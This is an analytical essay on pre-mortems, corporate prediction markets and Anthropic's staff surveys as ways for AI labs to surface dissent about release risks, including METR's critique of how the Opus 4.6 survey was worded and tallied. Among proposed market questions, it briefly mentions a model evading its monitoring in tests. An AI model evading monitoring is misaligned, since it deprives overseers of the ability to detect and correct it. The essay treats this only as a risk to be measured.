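So a team that would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen. The extra three could include the one that later causes the project to fail, or they could be padding. Neither counting the reasons nor reading them closely would show which, because an imagined failure has no actual cause to compare them with. To test whether people identify correct reasons, researchers would need a project that had failed for established causes unknown to the participants.

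The claim has since appeared in machine learning guidance. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends pre-mortems to people who build such systems and repeats the 30 percent figure. It leaves out "correctly" but still presents the figure as a gain in the ability to identify reasons for future outcomes.

### Experiments on confidence

Klein helped to run the first well-known test of the full exercise, reported in Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. In the study, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. Collins reports that the students' confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a pre-mortem as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Students who listed only cons were also looking for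 faults, so the assumption that the plan had failed seems to have lowered confidence further.

The students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group. This should worry a lab more than reassure it, because a release team could lose confidence and then regain it in the same afternoon by listing fixes that nobody has built yet.

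Ten years later, *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reported two smaller experiments on a plan that asked students to change their email passwords within five days of a possible security breach. In the first, each of 53 students either imagined that the plan had completely failed, imagined that it had completely succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than those who did the unrelated task. In the second, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group. The researchers had predicted that confidence would fall more in the groups, but they found no significant difference. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Still, pre-mortems are meant to get colleagues to speak in front of each other, so they ought to have some added effect in a group, and this experiment found no sign of one.

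The largest set of studies, and the least favorable to pre-mortems, is in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021). It reported three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a pre-mortem, while others, depending on the study, imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Pre-mortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people who did them were also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Pre-mortems made no difference to whether participants took a later chance to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction.

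These participants were individuals recruited online, with no colleagues to offend, so the studies have little bearing on whether a pre-mortem makes people in a company more willing to speak up. But the habit of blaming outside causes could well carry over. The reasons Klein quotes from a session at a very large company include two plausible ones that were not the team's fault: interest in a project waned when the chief executive retired, and a government agency revised its policies.

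### Lower confidence and better calibration

Whether a fall in confidence is an improvement depends on how sure people should have been, though they tend to be too sure of their plans. People are well calibrated if the things they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. Suppose a release team lowers its estimate that a launch will go smoothly from 90 to 75 percent. If 70 percent of such launches go smoothly, the team has become much better calibrated. But the pre-mortem has made the team's judgement worse if the true figure is 95 percent, and a lab that delays releases because of it will gain nothing from the delay.

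Something like the second case has happened with another technique, calibration training, which made intelligence analysts less confident in general. This helped on a task where they had been overconfident, but on a task where they were already underconfident, it made them even more underconfident.

The pre-mortem studies report changes in confidence, but none reports that confidence came to match results more closely. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016), reviewing ways to correct biased judgement, wrote that prospective hindsight should reduce excessive optimism "in principle" but needed more research. They had firmer evidence for some other methods. Corporate finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the stock market's return, but only 33 percent of the ranges did. Asking people separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate, instead of for a single range, raises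 the share of correct ranges by about 20 percentage points. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. A lab that mainly wants better risk estimates should probably start with methods like these and compare its estimates with what happens.

### Better plans and fewer mistakes

Two studies come closer to showing that pre-mortems improve what a team does. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to review a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, find its risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.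 The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes.

The scenario came from a real project in which some serious risks had surprised the planners. Pre-mortem teams were more likely to name those risks, so this study supports Klein's use of the word "correctly" much better than the study he cited does. However, this study used a single scenario and somewhere between 17 and 25 teams, and nobody carried out the revised plans.

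In the other study, people carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. They planned half the challenges with a shortened pre-mortem and the rest with their usual method. With the pre-mortem, the teams made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. (A 2017 master's thesis on the same experiment gives the number of cadets as 52.) The experiment is the best evidence that the exercise can improve performance, but the cadets learned within minutes whether a plan had worked, and no career or share price depended on the result.

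The same thesis compared pre-mortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. In another experiment, 82 people produced more reasons with the pre-mortem when the plan was complex and unfamiliar. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any instruction to think hard about what could go wrong.

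No one seems to have run a controlled experiment on pre-mortems with people since 2021. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project and reported no comparison group. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent that. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

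That is roughly what the method's admirers would predict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted would lead people to adjust it, but generally not to abandon it. Koller and Lovallo, who advise holding the exercise after the decision to proceed, go further, saying it is not designed to change that decision. They think people talk more readily at that point because the project is no longer at stake. They also think neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. Klein's version, by contrast, lets the project manager decide what to do with the list.

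### A pre-mortem on releasing a model

In a hypothetical pre-mortem, eight people at a lab meet two weeks before it releases a model that can work unattended on customers' computers. They include the release manager, a researcher who tests models, a security engineer and a policy analyst. The leader tells them that six months have passed and the release has gone so badly that the company has withdrawn the model, and they then write for five minutes.

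The researcher writes that the lab had tested the model without the payment tools that customers later connected to it. The security engineer writes that the lab was monitoring its own service but not the version it sold through a cloud company. Someone else remembers that only two people knew how to shut the model down quickly, and both were on holiday. The policy analyst writes that the lab had seen a bad test result and launched anyway because a rival had launched on the Monday.

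The first three problems have fairly obvious fixes, and the lab would be glad to know about them. People leave reasons like the fourth out of ordinary meetings, so getting it onto the list would be a success for the method. But the only remedy is to be willing to miss the launch date, and the release manager, who takes the list away, may be the person least willing to do that. If the group behaves like Gandhi and colleagues' participants, it will also list many reasons about reckless customers and clumsy regulators.

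Suppose the analyst's real objection is that the lab should not be building such models at all, because each release pushes rivals to go faster. This objection falls outside the exercise, because the leader defined failure as a release that goes badly and the analyst thinks successful releases cause the harm. A list of reasons for the withdrawal will also omit dangers nobody in the room has noticed and harms too gradual to show up in six months.

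A lab could instead ask everyone to imagine that it is 2035 and the company's work has made the world more dangerous, and to write down how that happened. "We sped up the race" would then be a good answer. The last step, strengthening the plan, would be difficult. The chief executive would be responsible for it as the plan's project manager, and a change such as better monitoring would not address the objection that the company should not be at the frontier.

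### Pre-mortems in organizations

It is unclear whether any AI lab holds pre-mortems on its releases or strategy, but the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, used them for almost eight years. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from that period and concluded that they had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. The reviewers were practitioners who already liked the technique, but their review does suggest that pre-mortems can become routine where mistakes are dangerous, perhaps because a session takes few resources and seldom threatens the project.

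The lab might prefer not to write the list down, because a document in which its own staff explain how a release led to disaster would interest journalists and, after an accident, the lawyers of anyone harmed. But without a record, the policy analyst cannot show later that the release manager heard the warning and dropped it.

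## Google's internal prediction markets

An internal prediction market collects warnings without a meeting, whereas in a pre-mortem a policy analyst has to read a warning aloud, and a release manager can then ignore it. Employees bet on whether something will happen, such as a launch by a certain date, and their trading odds become a forecast that colleagues can see. Google has run two of these markets, and economists have studied the first in detail.

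### How a bet becomes a probability

The simplest contract pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, who reviewed company markets for the lending firm Upstart in 2021, give the example of one that pays $1 if a party wins an election. If it trades at 54 cents, traders as a group consider a win 54 percent likely, because a 54 percent chance of a dollar is worth 54 cents on average. Google wanted staff to read its prices this way. IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well* quotes the company's explanation that events priced at 10 cents should happen about 10 percent of the time.

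Suppose the question is whether a product will ship by September 30. "Yes" contracts trade at 70 cents and "no" contracts at 30. An engineer on a neighbouring team knows that the security review has not started, and puts the chance of shipping on time at 40 percent. A "no" contract pays $1 if the product is late, so the engineer values it at 60 cents and buys 100 of them for $30. They gain $70 if the product is late and lose $30 if it ships on time, so by their own estimate their average gain is 0.6 × $70 − 0.4 × $30 = $30.

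The purchase raises the price of "no", and the engineer has a reason to keep buying until the price nears 60 cents or their money runs out. Colleagues then see the odds of an on-time launch fall, though nobody has openly contradicted the product manager. Anyone who thinks the engineer is wrong can profit by taking the other side.

Traders in Google's prediction markets used play money called Goobles. IT Business' *Google searches for way to improve business decisions* reports that they were anonymous to each other, but not to Bo Cowgill, a Google employee who helped create the market, or to Cowgill's fellow researchers. Their protection therefore depended on the researchers keeping their identities confidential.

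A market price also doesn't show why people bet as they did. The three managers in the hidden profile would probably all have bet on the release going well, and the price would have reflected their mistake. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of experimental markets which found that prices reflect public information much better than private information. This is a weakness when a market is used to find out what only one employee knows.

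### Three markets and their experts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compared markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a privately owned producer of fuels, chemicals and building materials. (In the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) call Koch "Firm X".)

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
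| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | Hand-picked experts |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly sales and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Draw for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

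The fairest comparison with experts is at Ford, where specialists already produced official weekly sales forecasts, which matter for ordering parts and planning production. The market's mean squared error, an average of squared misses that gives large ones more weight, was about 25 percent lower than the experts'. That makes the typical miss roughly 14 percent smaller. But the comparison covered only 78 forecasts, for six vehicle models over 13 weeks. If the market and the experts had been equally good, a gap that large would have appeared about one time in ten.

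The market's error was 27 percent lower than the experts' at Google and 8 to 9 percent lower at Koch, and chance is a much less likely explanation there. But these experts were weaker competition because they had not made formal forecasts. They had only helped write the questions, for instance by dividing the possible number of Gmail users into ranges that seemed equally likely. Google's comparison also covered only demand for its products. Nobody compared market prices with expert forecasts on whether projects would finish on time, where employees are most likely to know that an official plan is wrong.

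### New hires, share prices and desk neighbours

Google's traders also did worst on deadlines. They overpaid for contracts on outcomes that were good for the company, and this bias was largest for project completion. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that a 50-cent contract on a project finishing on time paid out only about 25 cents on average. Traders showed no statistically clear optimism about product demand and quality, and they leaned towards pessimism about outside news. At Ford, traders overrated new car features, especially those that staff were lukewarm about. Koch's prices showed almost no bias, but its employees neither controlled the events they were trading on nor had promised to deliver them.

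Google's employees were too optimistic about the company's schedules, even though the markets hid their identities and offered prizes for accuracy. Some may have been trying to make their projects look good. Project members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to take the optimistic side. Mood also affected prices. After a 2 percent rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher, even though one day's share price has very little bearing on whether a Gmail feature will launch on time. The swings could be larger at a lab whose staff have most of their wealth in its shares.

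*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), the earlier study of the same market, found that newly hired employees were more optimistic than their colleagues. Most came straight from university and may have mistaken goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet 65 percent of the time. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made better returns.

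Where people sat also affected their bets. Google (2008) reported that the trades of people in nearby cubicles were the best predictor of an employee's own trades. Records of office moves showed that the correlation began soon after people began sitting together, so like-minded people choosing to sit near each other was not the only cause. Ten bets from one corner of an office therefore contain less information than ten bets from ten buildings. Cowgill and colleagues also found that participation and success were skewed towards engineers and other quantitative staff, so the traders weren't a cross-section of the company.

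The optimism had disappeared by the end of the two and a half years that the researchers studied. Experienced traders bet against it and profited, while unsuccessful ones tended to leave. On average, only 36 percent of one quarter's traders traded again in the next. Ford changed the rules of its features market after about two weeks, too soon for a similar improvement. A lab that tries a market for only a month may see it when it is least accurate.

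### From Prophit to Gleangen

Google's first market, Prophit, changed at least one decision. For six quarters the company had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then explained that management had changed its plans for the team and now wanted a different kind of candidate. Google filled the post that quarter. *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, `Star Wars' Success* (Harrison, 2008) reported that managers also used market prices as a reference in strategy meetings.

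It is hard to find evidence beyond the anecdote. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to randomly choose which company goals got a market and test whether those goals went better, but there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect. Accuracy would also have been a poor measure of the markets' success, since the people who bet against the executive hire lost their bets because managers heeded their useful warning.

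Google abandoned Prophit in 2011, according to *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) by Dan Schwarz, who built the successor, Gleangen, in 2020. Gambling law had prevented Google from launching Prophit to the public. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* adds that Prophit's founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it.

Gleangen attracted far more people, with over 10,000 employees making more than 175,000 predictions within about a year. Anyone could propose a question, and moderators rewrote the bad ones. The most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. But Googlers told Astral Codex Ten that they saw no evidence that executives paid it much attention.

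Schwarz explained in the article, and in an online discussion of it that mfro started, that Gleangen had a question on when Google would add language models to Gmail, but executives would rather have known when Microsoft would add them to Outlook. Forecasts about a company's own progress also cause trouble for managers, who have promised that progress to others, whereas hardly anyone minds a forecast about a competitor. Forecasting competitors' progress instead is sensible advice for getting a market accepted, but it would remove most of the market's value for internal dissent.

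### Why companies drop their markets

The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the automated trading system that Ford and Koch used, has a less forgiving explanation. Information Transfer Economics' *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) relays his reply to a colleague who said the markets in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study had worked well. Hanson replied that this depends on what "worked" means, because the companies discontinued them. He thinks markets are too politically disruptive because they expose hypocrisy and take away excuses.

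Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had a prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a famous debacle, which the researchers could not name. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a video game company, which did not want to be named, where more senior employees made less accurate forecasts.

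Even the four closures may have had other causes. Managers may already have known about the problem and not wanted to demoralize everyone else. Or they may have worried that a price predicting the failure of a major project was inside information, which would force them to restrict employees' share trading or tell shareholders early. Four cases that researchers happened to hear about are also weak evidence of how often such closures happen. Google's executives laughed at a bad forecast and kept the market.

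Google had plenty of traders both times, so low participation is a poor explanation for what happened there. Legal limits did hurt the markets. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said that the questions the company most wanted to ask, such as whether an acquisition would go through, were so sensitive that anyone who saw the price would become an insider. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, including advertising revenue, which left organizers with questions whose answers were less valuable.

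The markets were then easy to drop because they were of limited use. Yagudin and colleagues point out that good questions are hard to write, that somebody has to maintain the system, and that managers may not notice even a considerable improvement in their decisions. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when the company stopped collaborating with academics, and they say Google's ended when its main advocates left. They are much more confident that companies fail to adopt markets than about why.

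Managers do seem to shut some markets that embarrass them, but the better-supported explanation for Prophit's closure is that its champions left and too few decisions depended on it. Koch's market doesn't help show which explanation is right, because it avoided the political, legal and practical problems together. It ran for almost five years at a private company, covered outside events and had a senior planner in charge. Executives have no need to close a market they ignore, so Gleangen's survival shouldn't reassure dissenters much either.

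### Betting on catastrophe

An AI lab would have a further problem, because a prediction market depends on paying the people who turn out to be right. If a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2035, a researcher who puts the chance at 20 percent has no financial reason to pay even 1 cent for it, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar. The seller would never have to pay out, so the price will stay near zero whether traders think extinction is impossible or likely. Play money doesn't help, because nobody would be alive to benefit from a high ranking. A smaller disaster causes the same problem if it destroys the company that owes the prizes.

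Paying the pessimist in advance avoids this problem in principle. An optimist hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if everyone is still alive on the agreed date. Ignoring interest, a fair repayment is $100 divided by the probability of survival, which comes to $200 at a 50 percent chance of extinction and $102.04 at 2 percent. Ordinary interest over a few years would exceed that extra $2.04, so at 2 percent the terms would mostly reflect how much each person wanted cash.

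A lab could instead run markets on nearer events that bear on the danger and leave somebody to pay the winners:

- Will outside evaluators find that the next model evades its monitoring in more than 5 percent of tests?
- Will the lab postpone the release by two weeks or more for safety reasons?
- Within six months of release, will the lab confirm a kind of misuse that its safety case had called unlikely?

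Ford similarly asked traders whether a focus group would like a feature, instead of waiting years to learn whether it would sell. Those markets had the worst-calibrated prices in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study, and even a perfect forecast of a focus group's reaction may be a bad forecast of sales. Likewise, traders could correctly predict the result of every monitoring test and learn little about a danger that the tests miss.

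A poorly worded question can also measure what a company will say about its model, which the company's leaders control. One example is *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a play-money question open to the public. A "yes" required Anthropic to announce, clearly and without hedging, by the end of 2025 that a model had reached a level of danger defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the protections for that level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, while saying that it had not established that the model required them.

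Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on questions about the future of AI. Also, no prediction market contract can settle whether a lab should be at the frontier, because nobody will observe what would have happened if it had stopped.

### Markets at AI labs

Google is the only major AI developer known to have an internal prediction market. Schwarz's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk, 2026) describes Gleangen as the company's current market, though Schwarz left Google in 2022. There is no public sign that Google's AI researchers use Gleangen to forecast risks. No other AI lab appears to have reported an internal market or forecasting platform since 2025. Anthropic has surveyed staff on whether a model could replace a researcher, but surveys, unlike prediction markets, do not reward accurate answers.

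Recent news about labs and betting concerns public prediction markets, where companies are trying to stop employees from trading on secrets, as Drew describes in *When Will We Reach AGI*. OpenAI fired an employee for such trading in 2026. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) reports that in May US authorities charged a Google engineer with fraud over bets that allegedly relied on confidential search data.

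Varian's problem applies to any lab whose employees hold publicly traded shares, because a company-wide price on whether the next model will be late could give all of them inside information. The lab could limit such a market to people who already know the release plans. Koch's record suggests that a few dozen traders can be enough for accurate prices, but this limit would probably exclude the junior engineer who has noticed a problem.

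## Anthropic's staff survey on whether a model could replace a researcher

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it based a safety judgement mainly on a survey of its staff. At the time, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Such models might speed up AI research so much that the company's methods for assessing risk could no longer keep up.

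Anthropic had previously relied on automated research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored about 0.61 on one set of tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out. On another, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster using an experimental setup. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document on testing published with a release, that most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence. It based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

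### Sixteen answers

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been judging a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gave the original split in its detailed account of the survey but gave the result as 0 of 16 in its summary.

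Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the company's periodic reports assessing how risky its models are, left out the original split. It stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

Anthropic could have reported all five dissenting answers, rather than a unanimous result, and probably still reached the same conclusion. A few months earlier, it had surveyed 18 people, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, who each spent over two hours testing Claude Opus 4.5 on their own work. Anthropic had set a rule that the survey would count against the model having the capability if fewer than half the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below a tripling. The Opus 4.6 survey had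 no such rule, but its original answers would have met both conditions, since five of 16 is 31 percent and the median estimate was a doubling, though the two surveys did not ask identical questions.

### What METR found

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, began an official review of this part of the Risk Report in March and published it in May 2026. The original version assessed the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. METR wrote the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the assumption that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

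One of METR's more serious criticisms concerned the lowest option on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have counted 16 answers of "unlikely" whether all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. A 40 percent chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months is a reason to start preparing now, and it doesn't support a claim that the risk is very low.

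Readers could infer more about the group's average from the original answers than from the final ones. If "likely" meant at least 50 percent and "already possible" meant 100, the average was at least (11 × 0 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 100) ÷ 16, or about 22 percent, even if the other eleven people all meant zero. If everyone ends up at "unlikely", the average can be anything from zero to just under 50 percent.

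METR also thought the survey's wording might lead participants to understate the model's abilities. The title named ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and the opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. METR considered this a minor issue, and the line is fairly even-handed, but the heading above the most important question was less so. There, Anthropic said it wanted to understand the capabilities of an entry-level replacement "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Participants who did expect to see them had to contradict the heading to answer.

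Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to expect that strong pressure had been applied in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. The METR summary of the original review says Anthropic miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR suggested it would have been more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent. METR dropped the criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the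 text. One answer in 16 is a small error, but Anthropic had treated the lack of an answer as agreement, as Janis thought close-knit groups treat silence, and this person had originally disagreed.

METR listed the sample size as a minor weakness too. If 17 percent of technical staff thought a model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

METR also doubted that staff can judge accurately how AI affects their work, especially when they have spent little time with a model. Better answer options and more respondents would not have fixed this problem. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. This kind of error could make staff think a model is more capable than it is, which is the opposite of the bias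 METR saw in the survey's wording, and nobody knows which bias was larger at Anthropic.

The survey also asked about full replacement, and METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers. If models ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. That would have remained possible even if all sixteen respondents had put the chance of full replacement at 1 percent and been well calibrated.

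METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report. The five dissenters may well have been wrong about the model, but the survey was too weak to show that.

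### Why follow-up and anonymity conflict

Someone at Anthropic was able to match five people's answers to their names and send them direct messages, so the survey was not anonymous. Anthropic's description of the survey doesn't mention a promise of confidentiality.

Someone who gets even a polite follow-up message from a colleague learns that their answer attracted attention and, if they compare notes, that "unlikely" did not. Next time they may choose the answer that brings no message. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). There is no evidence that any of the five gave in to pressure, but outsiders can't distinguish a person who had misread the question from one who preferred not to argue about it.

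If the survey had been anonymous, Anthropic could not have asked the five what they meant, and some of them had probably misunderstood the question. An organization that wants to both protect respondents and clarify their answers has to give up some of each, or clarify the question for everyone.

Following up with only one side distorts the count even if nobody feels pressure to change their answer. Suppose 12 of 16 people think a model falls short and four think it qualifies, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three of the 12 then answer that it qualifies, and one of the four answers that it doesn't, which makes six answers that it qualifies. The company talks to those six people, and the three who misread the question correct their answers. The count is now three instead of the true four, because the company never talked to the person who wrongly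 answered that the model falls short.

Anthropic had little to lose commercially from a different result. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security that it already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic described the model as being in a "gray zone" and published such a report anyway, so this episode doesn't show how the company would treat five awkward answers that could block a release.

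### Later surveys

Anthropic ran a similar survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it announced in April 2026.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Rule for reading the answers | Set in advance | None | None reported |
| Original answers closest to "yes" | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 2 said it was already possible, 3 that it was likely within three months | 1 said it was already a replacement, 4 gave it a 50 percent chance within three months |
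| Individual follow-up | None reported | With all 5 | None |
| Reported number who thought the model met the threshold | 0 | 0 | No adjusted number |

This time Anthropic published the original numbers. It suspected they would have fallen after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one. Anthropic didn't give a reason, but METR had sent it a list of disagreements on March 25, and that criticism may have had some influence. Readers of the Mythos system card could at least see that some staff disagreed with the official view.

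But the survey also mattered less by then, because a new version of the RSP had replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one. A model now had to be able to substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or contribute to something like a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes these determinations, judged so based on talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement to outsiders, and the conversations produced no count of staff who disagreed that anyone could check.

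The AI research section of the Claude Opus 5 system card, from later in 2026, reports no staff poll on whether the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic relied on everyday use of the model, a trend line built from many benchmarks, and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its work. Those measures include productivity estimates, but Anthropic publishes only some of them, for competitive reasons.

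The August 2026 Risk Report covered a still stronger internal model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs that models were accelerating research and development. After reading the Risk Report, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that substantial numbers of engineers had begun to say that models might fully replace junior employees within several months. Five people initially held that view in February, but Mowshowitz gives no figure for August, so it is hard to tell how far opinion had moved.

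The August report also included a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview can reliably handle. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent.

METR had recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "less than 1 percent" or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long participants had used the model. Anthropic has shown no public sign of adopting any of these recommendations, apart from adding two participants. METR also advised finding better leading indicators, such as measures of algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic has done more on this, with CoBench and its measures of acceleration. It has therefore mostly moved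 away from the survey instead of fixing it. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure a model, but the survey also gave individual employees a place to record their disagreement, which a benchmark does not.

### Polls across the labs

No other AI lab appears to have published a staff poll on the danger or capability of its models. Anthropic's surveys covered a narrow part of the house view. Anthropic asked staff what a model could do, but it has not described any question about how likely a catastrophe is or whether the company should be at the frontier.

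The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI employees, developed a survey with Coventry University and opened it to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether people know of concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their employer evaluates concerns, and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

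Anthropic knew who its respondents were, whereas AIWI lets people withhold even their employer's name and so can't easily confirm that they work at a lab. It recruits through channels where it has some idea of who will respond, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. Looking for those patterns is in tension with its promise to collect no metadata, and a nervous employee might notice. The people who respond will probably be unusually worried, unusually trusting of AIWI, or both, so the results may be better evidence of the kinds of obstacles people face than of how many people face them. AIWI also says it won't compare companies, which may encourage loyal employees to take part but will make the results less useful for judging any one lab.

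### A better poll

A lab could fix most of the faults METR found with little effort. A neutral version of Anthropic's question might read: "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that within three months this model could do the full job of an entry-level researcher in your area, given modest improvements to its tools?" The lab would first define "the full job" and perhaps ask people to apply the definition to an easy example, which would catch many misunderstandings before they answered the question. It would also write down, before anyone responds, what result would change its decision.

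If some answers still looked confused, the lab could send the clarified question to all participants and keep both sets of answers. It would then publish the whole distribution of answers, along with the number of people who didn't answer and how long the participants had used the model.

The distribution matters because averages can hide dissent. Suppose 14 people answer 2 percent and two answer 90 percent. The median is 2 percent, which looks reassuring, and the mean is 13 percent, a figure nobody gave. Neither figure shows that two people with access to the model think almost everyone else is badly wrong. The lab would want to know what those two have seen the model do, and whether they work in the same area, one where it might be unusually strong.

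The Delphi method gathers experts' judgments without making them argue in a meeting. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, developed it in the 1950s. A coordinator collects estimates and reasons from each expert separately, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks them to answer again, usually for two or more rounds. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds of questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360.

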